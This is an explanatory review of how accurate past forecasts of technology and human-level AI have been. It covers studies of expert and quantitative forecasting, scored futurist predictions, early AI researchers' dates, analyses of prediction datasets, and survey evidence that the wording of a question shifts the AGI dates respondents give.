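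Mullins's summary also states that all the methods beat an uninformed guess, but the test behind that statement could only detect methods that did significantly *worse* than guessing. It found none, which doesn't show that the experts did better than guessing, and their 17% was below the 21% baseline.

### Do forecasters expect things too soon?

Fye and Mullins each found that technology forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Many people assume instead that forecasts are usually too optimistic, and Scientific American, reviewing Isaac Asimov's predictions for 2014, concluded that new technology almost always arrives late.

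Only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts in Mullins's analysis had a date on which the event happened. Those forecasts erred towards caution, with the events happening about six years earlier than predicted on average. This average leaves out events that had still not happened, and the forecasts of those events are the most likely to have been far too early. Across all methods, Mullins could calculate an error in years for only 236 of the 423 forecasts. Even if the errors balance out among events that happened, the full set of forecasts could still have a strong bias towards optimism.

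Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at judging whether an event will happen, since the events they predicted eventually took place most often, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when, since their dates were more accurate. For AI, this would suggest giving some weight to experts who say that a milestone is achievable, without relying much on the year they name.

### Keeping the subject the same

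Comparisons of short-range and long-range forecasts are hard to interpret because people ask different questions at each range. A two-year question might be about the speed of a chip already in development, and a thirty-year question about fusion power. If forecasters do worse on the second, the reason may be the subject rather than the longer horizon. Long-range questions are also often about things that change slowly and are easy to predict, such as population, which can make long-range forecasting look more accurate than it is.

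The remedy is to forecast the same thing at different horizons. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for technology costs using hindcasts, which are forecasts made with only the data available at some past date and then compared with what followed.

They work with the logarithm of cost, so that a steady percentage fall is a straight line. Each year the log cost changes by a fixed trend plus a random shock of typical size *K*. The forecaster estimates the trend from the last *m* yearly changes and extends it τ years into the future. There are two ways for this to go wrong:

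- Shocks keep arriving after the forecast, and they accumulate. The variance (the average squared error) from τ independent shocks is K²τ.
- The estimated trend is a little off, with a variance of K²/m. Extending it for τ years multiplies the error by τ and the variance by τ², giving K²τ²/m.

The forecaster also has to estimate *K* from the same short record, which adds a correction. The expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², is

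(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

When the horizon is much shorter than the data record, most of the error comes from accumulated shocks, and the typical error grows roughly with the square root of the horizon. Once the horizon is longer than the record, most of the error comes from misjudging the trend, and it grows almost in proportion to the horizon. With five years of data, the typical error at twenty years is about nine times the error at one year.

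Suppose a technology has thirty years of data, its log cost falls by 0.10 a year (roughly 10%), and *K* is also 0.10. The typical error is then a factor of 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten and 1.8 after twenty. But the trend cuts the cost by a factor of 7.4 over those twenty years, so the chance that the technology costs more than it does today falls from about one in six after one year to less than one in a thousand after twenty. At longer horizons, the exact cost is harder to predict, but it is easier to predict whether the technology will be cheaper than today. Whether accuracy falls with the horizon therefore depends on the question as well as on the forecaster.

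These odds assume that the model is right and that each year's shock is independent of the last. Farmer and Lafond found that good and bad years tend to come in runs, so they extended the formula to allow for this, which increases the errors it predicts at long range. With the extended formula, they estimated about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

To test the formula, they fitted the trend to five yearly changes at a time and made every forecast the data allowed up to twenty years ahead, 6,391 in all. The formula described the errors well across 53 technologies, including transistors and beer. This is the clearest measured relation between horizon and accuracy in this literature, though far fewer of the technologies had records long enough to test the longest horizons.

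Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement over their full records, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the start of those records would not have known which ones to drop, so some of the success depends on hindsight. Experts also underestimated the cost of nuclear power in the United States, by about a factor of three for several decades.

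The results may also help explain why computing forecasts did well with Albright's judges. Technologies that improve quickly have larger cost shocks, but they also take less time to make up for a shock of a given size. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about the price of a transistor and still be nearly right about the year it reaches a given price. On Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, a technology whose log cost falls by 0.03 a year has a typical yearly shock of about 0.043, or 1.4 years of progress. At 0.50 a year, close to the rate for transistors, the typical shock is 0.40, or 0.8 years of progress.

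This applies to quantities with a long record. Forecasting AGI this way also requires knowing what level of the quantity is enough, which no cost curve shows.

### Political questions from one day to 25 years ahead

Human judgement is harder to test this way, because people asked to forecast as if it were 1990 can't forget what happened next. The nearest equivalent is to ask people the same question repeatedly as its closing date approaches.

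The Good Judgment Project ran a series of forecasting tournaments led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues. A review by Muehlhauser, published by Open Philanthropy, reports the forecasters' accuracy at different times before a question closed. The measure runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect, and corresponds roughly to how often forecasters put more than 50% on the answer that turned out to be right. About 375 days before closing, ordinary participants did no better than chance. Superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier rounds, did substantially better than chance at that point and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Both groups were almost always right by the end.

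Ordinary forecasters became much less accurate as the horizon lengthened within a single year, while the best forecasters lost surprisingly little accuracy. Muehlhauser thought this was at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining "fairly slowly" over longer periods, though that is a very long extrapolation. Most of the project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead, and the 375-day results can come only from questions that stayed open for more than a year. Those questions may be unusual, so even this comparison doesn't fully remove the effect of differences in question difficulty.

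In his earlier project, *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked experts for longer-range political forecasts on matters such as a country's growth, defence spending and borders, mostly 1, 3, 5, 10 or 25 years ahead. Each question had a fixed set of answers, such as spending rising, falling or staying about the same, so he could compare the experts with random choice.

Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", which people often quote against long-range forecasting in general. Muehlhauser went back to the scores and found a smaller drop than he had expected from that description. Also, when Tetlock published the results in 2005, "long-term" mostly meant three to five years. Only a few ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of the 25-year ones had.

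In the longer forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues reported on in 2023, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster as the horizon lengthened on topics where expertise had not helped at short range. This suggests testing any long-range claim of expertise by checking whether the experts can beat informed outsiders on the same subject over the next year or two.

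Open forecasting websites have so far provided little evidence about accuracy at these horizons. A 2021 analysis covered forecasts of five years or more on two of them, Metaculus and PredictionBook. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, found it hard to tell from the results whether the forecasters had done well or badly.

### Scoring the futurists

Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common reply was that people who make such claims have always been wrong. He responded in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* with a new set of scores.

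Karnofsky asked Arb Research to check the predictions of Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. He chose them because they thought seriously about future technology but were famous for their stories, so nobody could say he had picked them for being right. Arb searched only their non-fiction, about a third of it, and graded each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous. Karnofsky kept the predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. His hit rate leaves out ambiguous cases and near misses, while the last column of the table below counts them as wrong.

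| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Stricter hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He thought Clarke's forecasts were solid and Heinlein's were poor. He judged that the three together did about as well as he would expect of a thoughtful person making little effort. Today's AI forecasters put in much more work and state their uncertainty, so he expects them to do better. Even if they only match Asimov, he argues, a claim with a 50% chance of being right about something so important deserves attention.

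On a much harsher view, such records contain far fewer successes when the statements are graded as written, and most of those successes are dull. Futurists rarely predict a measurable result by a specific date, and a lenient grader can match almost any vague statement to something in the present. Some "predictions" are only remarks that something may happen, or safe bets that a current trend will continue. The extra care in modern AI forecasts may not help much either. If a model's answer depends mainly on one guessed input, attaching a probability to the answer doesn't make the guess more accurate.

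The scores provide some support for both sides. Counting near misses as failures lowers Asimov's score by only nine points and Clarke's by seven. Their successes were not all easy predictions, either. Among the predictions that Arb's graders considered bold for their time, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, and Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong. But Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong, and several of his better results came from predicting that impossible things such as time travel would not happen. The graders also had to judge, decades later, how surprising each prediction had been when it was made.

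The critics' complaint about dates is more damaging, because most of the predictions had no clear date and Arb usually filled in the average horizon from the same author's dated predictions. Only 25 of the 458 predictions in the table were about technology, had a definite date and counted as difficult. Of those, 11 were right, 7 were wrong and 7 were ambiguous. These results are enough to reject the idea that bold technological predictions always fail, which was the main idea Karnofsky was arguing against, but the sample is far too small to show how well anyone can time a breakthrough.

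#### Kurzweil's two records

The inventor Ray Kurzweil rates his forecasting record much higher than outside graders have. Of 147 predictions, he counts 115 as entirely correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning that they came true within a year or two of the predicted date, which gives him a success rate of 86%. Karnofsky reports that outside graders who checked the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book found about as many false or weakly false as true or weakly true.

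The 12 predictions that came true late explain only a little of the difference, since Kurzweil would still score 78% without them. The rest comes from choices about which statements to count and how to interpret them. A forecaster who predicts that a device will be common can claim success once shops sell it, while a sceptic may wait until most people own one. Forecasters who grade their own predictions make these choices themselves, and have an obvious reason to be generous.

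The same book's predictions for 2019 were much less accurate than those for 2009. In a follow-up, 52% of the grades were "false", and false or weakly false grades outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. These figures are rough, because volunteers did the grading and many marked only some of the predictions. They also cover only one book by one author. The longer horizon may not explain the whole drop in accuracy, because the 2019 predictions were also harder. Kurzweil expected progress to accelerate, so he predicted more radical changes for 2019 than for 2009.

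### Why the record is hard to apply

After looking for studies like these and commissioning one, Muehlhauser concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them. One obstacle was vague wording. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is not, because nobody specified how often a reliable forecast has to be right. Even precise forecasts can be impossible to check if no one kept the relevant statistics. Mullins could not verify about 43% of the forecasts that were clear enough to assess, and it's unknown whether those were more or less accurate than the rest.

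He also objected to Mullins treating every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. This allows every error to be measured in years by the same rule, but it can give odd results for forecasts that weren't about a first occurrence. He advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

Old forecasts seldom came with probabilities, and without them nobody can tell whether a forecaster who was right half the time was well calibrated or badly overconfident. Kahn and Wiener are unusual in having left enough clues about their confidence for their calibration to be debated. Karnofsky accepts that past futurists were often overconfident but distinguishes this from having nothing useful to say. That distinction is reasonable when deciding whether to take an idea seriously, but anyone making plans around a forecaster's 10% or 90% date needs those probabilities to be well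 calibrated.

A hit rate also means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Ideally, a second group would have answered the same questions at the same time, or someone would have recorded what a simple extrapolation gave. Muehlhauser found that such baselines were usually missing, and he was not convinced by the random guesses that Fye and Mullins used as one. Most of the old forecasters also had little reason to be careful, since nobody had planned to check their forecasts later.

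Modern AI forecasters have fixed some of these problems. Many state probabilities, define their milestones in detail and know that others will check the results. Muehlhauser noted that his colleagues also had advantages over Tetlock's experts, including training in calibration and the habit of starting from base rates. But Tetlock had chosen questions for which base rates existed, such as how often governing parties lose their majorities. Some of the questions Muehlhauser's colleagues forecast were about things that had never happened, and better habits help much less with those.

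## Past predictions of human-level AI and of other transformative technologies

People have been forecasting human-level AI since the 1950s, and all the famous early dates have passed without it. Many people see this as a reason to discount today's dates, often joking that AI has been twenty years away for seventy years.

### Six forecasters and their dates

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that machines would be able "within twenty years" to do "any work that a man can do". People usually date the line to a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who read many of these predictions in their original context, dates it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980 rather than 1985. Simon was wrong either way, since machines still can't do all human work in December 2026, especially physical work. But his claim was narrower than HLMI, because he did not expect machines to be cheaper at everything.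 In the same passage he predicted, more accurately, that people would keep their advantage in handling rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face service.

Simon's confidence came from programs that already existed. In a 1957 talk he described machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, forty years after the talk. Many early researchers had believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

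In 1959 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 his date was 1978. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he wrote more cautiously that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, meaning one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. By 1970 his date was 1994, give or take ten years.

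Good gave little support for his prediction. His 1962 argument was that anyone who could build a machine with the intelligence of a small lizard could build one with the intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and then one with Newton's for a little more. He had no measurements for any of these steps, and he called the date a guess. No machine surpassed people at everything intellectual by the end of the century, and none does in 2026. If "more probable than not" meant 60%, Good's Brier score is 0.36, moderately worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. He also expected the first such machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and the leading AI systems of 2026 are all artificial neural networks.

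The best-known prediction from Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, may have been made up. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in "three to eight years", but Minsky denied saying this. The same article called Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the Stanford robot Shakey was almost ready to explore the moon, although it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record of this that Muehlhauser found is from 1981.

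Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He pointed to programs that played games, learned, and handled mathematics and ordinary language. The problem was plainly not solved a generation later, in the 1990s, though someone might argue that it is substantially solved now, almost sixty years after his prediction.

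In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange with critics, the Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Hans Moravec accused these pioneers of trying to reach full intelligence by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought", when most of the work is unconscious and needs enormous computing power. Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated how much, starting from the retina, which makes about a million detections of edges or motion ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 trillion instructions a second. Extending the trend in computing costs, Moravec expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

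Hans Moravec revised his forecast for human-level AI several times. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls thinking in 1974 that a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings could assemble the hardware in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s, no such project had appeared, and he allowed about twenty years for a supercomputer, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. In the 1980s he stopped assuming such an effort and instead estimated when a $10,000 computer would be powerful enough, which came to about 2020 or 2030. In 2009 he allowed another 20 to 30 years (Grace 2015), so his date had hardly moved since the 1980s. His earlier dates depended on spending that never came, so we can't know whether they would have been right.

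Kurzweil has been more consistent still. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, quote him calling it one of his "key (and consistent) predictions" that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil bases his prediction on a supposed law of accelerating progress that covers evolution, technology and computing, with Moore's law as its main input. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass by 2029, and the bet has three years left. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but those conversations lasted five minutes and the bet requires two-hour interviews.

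Shane Legg (2009) gave a full probability distribution for the arrival of roughly human-level AGI, with a mode of 2025, a mean of 2028 and a 90% range of 2018 to 2036. He published it in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, the year before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind. He argued that computing power would soon stop being the obstacle, and that neuroscientists were finding in the brain the same kind of reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, that AI researchers already used. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^18 operations a second by 2020, but the first machine to do so officially arrived in 2022.

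In a comment on the post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that 90% confidence in such a narrow range needed an explanation of why other well-informed people disagreed. Legg answered that few people followed both neuroscience and AGI and that those he had asked gave similar dates, but he admitted that his sample was probably biased. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports his later view. Minimal AGI is an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and he expected full AGI three to six years after it. By his own account, his most likely year passed without AGI, but most of his original range is still open.

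| Forecaster | Year | Claim | Horizon | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a person can | 20 years | Missed |
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000, more likely than not | 35 years | Missed |
| Minsky | 1967 | AI "substantially solved" within a generation | About 30 years | Missed |
| Moravec | 1998 | Cheap computers suitable for humanlike robots in the 2020s | 22–31 years | Processing speed reached, humanlike robots not |
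| Kurzweil | 2002 | Computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | 27 years | Open |
| Legg | 2009 | Human-level AGI, 90% range 2018–2036 | 9–27 years | Open, most likely year passed |

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Armstrong and Sotala used a larger sample than these six famous people. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had compiled it by searching the literature. It contained 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year for human-level AI. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year by which the forecaster put the chance at 50%, if given. If a forecaster gave a date only for a weaker or a superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged.

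The dates in the predictions Armstrong and Sotala analysed varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. The one cluster was at 16 to 25 years ahead, which included 21 of the 62 predictions they labelled as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts offered nothing beyond what non-experts could, and that recent predictions probably shared the faults of the failed ones.

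The first conclusion came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had a column for how people reached their predictions but none for who was an expert. One possible entry in that column was "expert authority", meaning roughly that the forecast rested on expert intuition with no further argument. Exactly 62 predictions had that entry. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec were each counted as experts when they gave no reasons and as non-experts when they did. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

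When Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them, the groups no longer looked alike. AGI researchers put AI 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. In its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts cut the 95 entries to 65 by removing duplicates, survey summaries and other doubtful cases, and found the same split. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The AGI researchers may have known more, but people who think AGI is close are also more likely to work on it, and these data are not enough to separate the two explanations.

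The second conclusion has a subtler problem, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* illustrates with an invented case. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, equal numbers of people predict AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, three groups of ten-year predictions have failed, two of twenty-year predictions and one of thirty-year predictions. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all predictions. Failed predictions are therefore shorter than average even when the mix of predictions stays the same from decade to decade. If the failures instead have the same horizons as the whole collection, later forecasters must have chosen shorter horizons than earlier ones did, so the match isn't evidence that they were repeating the same mistake.

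AI Impacts also compared predictions made before 2000 with those made after and found similar horizons. This is some evidence against the forecasters, since people learning from events should have shortened or lengthened their horizons over the decades. The evidence is weak because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another.

#### The Maes-Garreau law

A popular explanation for the dates people predict for AI is wishful thinking about escaping death. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, named the Maes-Garreau law after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive at the latest date when they could still be alive to enjoy it. Maes looked up everyone she could find who had publicly predicted when minds would be copied into computers, and each had chosen roughly the year they would turn seventy. Nobody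 kept the data, according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*.

The Maes-Garreau law, which says that people predict a technology they hope for will arrive near the end of their own lives, does not hold for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the law held, older people would also give much shorter horizons than younger ones, but AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted years to AI, which is practically zero. The law may still apply to predictions of mind copying, which would save the forecaster's life, while human-level AI might not. The weaker claim that many people expect AI within their lifetimes is true, but it covers any young person who gives a date 30 years away.

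### Which predictions enter the record

People who expected AI to take centuries had little reason to publish a date. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that machines for pattern recognition and translation might need a quite different kind of computer, which people might find very hard to design. Because he gave no year, no dataset of predictions includes him. Muehlhauser found that most early AI publications contain no timeline. He also found that about 70% of the collected predictions come from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people whom the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

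AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early predictions of AI are more likely to be published or recorded than late ones. Early predictions are more surprising, and surprising views make better books. Someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to warn people than someone who expects it in a hundred. In a discussion of the year 2050, only those who expect AI by then will bring it up. The people who compile predictions can add to the bias. In the original dataset, they recorded Kurzweil's side of his bet with Kapor as a prediction but left out Kapor's side.

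Surveys avoid much of this by asking everybody. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements from similar people and estimated that these biases make the median predicted date less than a decade earlier. That is worth correcting for, but it is too small to explain Simon's error of more than forty years.

The one survey from the early period was less optimistic than the famous quotations. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated when computers would reach adult human level. About 27% said within twenty years, 32% said fifty years and 42% said longer than that. The median answer was fifty years, although the survey seems to have offered no choice between twenty and fifty. The 42% who said more than fifty years were right, provided that AI did not reach that level before 2022.

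The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) selects heavily for failures, with categories for "falsified" and "open" predictions but none for those that came true. It attributes the *Life* quotation to Minsky. It also marks Legg's 2011 forecast as falsified because it treats 2018 as his predicted date, though he gave AI only a 10% chance of arriving by then, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, 90% of dates given a 10% chance would pass without the event.

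### Flight, nuclear energy, fusion and computing

Other technologies offer a check, because for some of them we know how the story ended.

Predictions of powered flight were at first too optimistic and then, even among the best-informed people, too pessimistic. In 1843, sixty years before the first powered aeroplane flew, the English inventor William Henson and his partners promoted an Aerial Transit Company that would carry passengers abroad in a steam-powered aeroplane. In 1901 Wilbur Wright, disappointed by that summer's glider tests, told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers then built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of different wing shapes for themselves. They flew in December 1903, ten weeks after *The New York Times* guessed that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years.

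Ernest Rutherford, the leading expert on nuclear energy, dismissed it in September 1933, a year after his laboratory had split the atom. He said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the method he knew, which used far more energy than it released. The physicist Leo Szilard read the remark in a newspaper and soon afterwards realized that a reaction would keep itself going if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. He didn't know which element would do it. Chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, and the first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's remark. Later predictions were too optimistic. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter".

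Fusion is the closest parallel to the joke that human-level AI is always decades away. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who presided over the 1955 Geneva conference on atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. American planners in 1976 were more careful and tied their dates to budgets. They estimated that a demonstration plant might run around 1990 with the greatest effort, but might never run if spending stayed low. Funding fell short. In December 2022, a laboratory in California got more energy out of a fusion target than its lasers had put in, but the lasers had drawn about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the target released. Nobody sells electricity from fusion, half a century after Bhabha's deadline.

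The cost of computing is different because forecasters had a long series of measurements. Moravec plotted the computing power that $1,000 would buy from 1900 onwards. That power rose a thousandfold by 1940 and another millionfold by 1980. Engineers repeatedly explained why this growth had to stop, but each time it continued. In the mid-1970s they warned that components a few micrometres across were near the limit, and in 1996 a new round of articles predicted that the growth could last perhaps ten more years.

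Moravec's own forecast from that curve was impressively close on speed for one made 27 years ahead. A graphics card that Nvidia launched in January 2025 for $1,999, roughly $1,000 in 1998 money, performs about 105 trillion operations a second, just over his figure for the brain. But the price doesn't include the computer the card needs to run, and the card has only about 1/3,000 of the memory he thought necessary.

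These four cases are famous, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts err in each direction, but they do show why the predictions failed. Wright and Rutherford extrapolated from the failure of existing methods, and in each case one missing piece soon turned up. Bhabha assumed that a known principle would soon become a working machine.

### Has AI always been twenty years away?

According to the argument from the record, well-informed people have said for seventy years that human-level AI was about twenty years off, and they were wrong every time. The conclusion is that similar predictions today are probably wrong too, and that the true date is much later.

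People have not always predicted that human-level AI would arrive soon. Muehlhauser found only three published individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks. Researchers who remembered the 1960s spent much of the boom warning against exaggeration.

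Some forecasters have kept roughly the same date for AI instead of moving it a year later every year, as they would if AI were always twenty years away. Kurzweil's has stayed at 2029. Legg's has been between 2025 and 2028 since about 1999, so his horizon has shrunk from a quarter of a century to a couple of years. These two are not a fair sample, because people like to quote forecasters who held firm. Legg's current target, "minimal AGI", may also be easier to reach than the human-level AGI he had in mind before.

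Every forecast of human-level AI whose date has passed was wrong, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because until a technology arrives, a forecast of its arrival can fail only by being too early. In November 1903, a month before the first powered flight, every predicted date for powered flight that had passed had also been wrong. Fusion has the same record today and is not a month from success, so a record of failed forecasts doesn't show how close a technology is.

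The failed predictions are also not independent evidence. Simon, Good and Minsky were all wrong because nobody had built human-level AI by 2000, and they shared methods and, as Minsky himself said, opinions. The decades without human-level AI are evidence against early arrival dates, but Laplace's rule of succession already takes into account each year without it. Someone who applies the rule and then lowers the probability further because of the failed predictions counts the same years twice.

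If the cynics are right that a third of forecasters will say "about twenty years" whatever the facts, then hearing it again would be no evidence about when AI will arrive, and so no reason to think it is forty years away. Armstrong and Sotala drew the more modest lesson that people should dramatically increase their uncertainty. That means allowing for earlier dates as well as later ones. A forecaster who widens an 80% range from 2033–2050 to 2029–2070 has added later dates, but has also moved the date by which they give AI a 10% chance of arriving from 2033 to 2029.

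#### Whether the grounds have changed

A better test of today's forecasts is whether they rest on evidence that the failed ones lacked. Simon, Good and Minsky had seen striking demonstrations but had no trend to extrapolate. Moravec recalled that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions a second for decades, because falling costs led to cheaper machines rather than faster ones. He and Kurzweil could extrapolate a hardware trend, but they still had to guess how much hardware human-level AI would need. Moravec's estimate for the brain rose from 1 trillion operations a second to 10 trillion and then to 100 trillion. If computing power doubles every 12 to 18 months, that hundredfold increase delays the predicted date by only seven to ten years, which may be why his forecasts became so stable.

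Forecasters in 2026 can also extend trends in what AI systems do, such as METR's task-completion horizon. This is a real difference, but they still have to decide what level is enough, and the early researchers also thought they were watching capabilities grow. Critics in the 1980s called the early researchers' mistake the "first-step fallacy", the belief that success with a simple system is the first step towards an intelligent one. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made much the same criticism of AI methods in 1965. Muehlhauser found Dreyfus's critique largely correct and impressive in hindsight, but wasn't sure he would have believed it at the time.

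Armstrong and Sotala also suggested judging a predicted date by asking whether AI needs grind, a large amount of known work that people can schedule fairly well, or insight, a new idea that could come at any time or not at all. People who argue that enough computing power will produce AI treat the whole problem as grind, and often fail to show that no insight is missing. Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They wrote in 2012 that its age hinted it would probably not be solved soon.

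In 2012, after 153 years of failed attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it was sensible to doubt that a proof would come soon. Gott's rule, which uses only elapsed time, would have given an 8% chance of a proof within the next 14 years. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes how AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof in November 2026. The earlier attempts were a poor guide to what would happen once these systems existed, because mathematicians had made them without such help. The same could be true of seventy years without AGI, if the methods of the 2020s are different in kind from earlier ones. Someone who thinks they are only a better version of the 1960s demonstrations, which succeeded on simplified problems, should give the old failures more weight, but the Riemann hypothesis is hard to describe as a simplified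 problem.

#### Errors in both directions

People have also often been wrongly confident that a technology was far off. Muehlhauser's impression from reading old forecasts and histories of invention, described in *Futurism's Track Record*, is that respectable opinion almost always greatly underestimated what would become feasible, while futurists judged feasibility far better but often expected things too soon. The underestimates are harder to collect because people who dismiss an idea seldom attach a date. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine", for example, had no date and would not appear in a dataset of timelines.

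Predictions about AI in board games have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, thought that beating the best players might take another ten years, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Recent forecasts that missed have mostly been too pessimistic, like Coulom's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and Todd himself had all expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly.

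## Experiments on how the wording of the question changes the date

Survey respondents, unlike people who publish their own predictions, do not choose the question they answer, and a small change in its wording can move their predicted date for general AI by decades. The best evidence for this comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the AI Impacts survey that defined HLMI and FAOL, because it included a randomised experiment.

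### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

In October 2023 the survey team emailed about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) explains that each participant was randomly assigned one of two kinds of question. Half got fixed-years questions, which asked how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half got fixed-probabilities questions, which asked how many years it will be until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Each participant got the same kind of question throughout.

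Both kinds of question ask for three points on the same cumulative probability curve. More than 800 people in each group answered about HLMI, so the typical answers should trace nearly the same curve. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the data and gives the medians.

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Probability within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
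| Probability within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Probability within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |

The fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, in 2043. The fixed-years group did not reach 50% until 40 years away, in 2063. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the wording is the only plausible cause of a gap that large.

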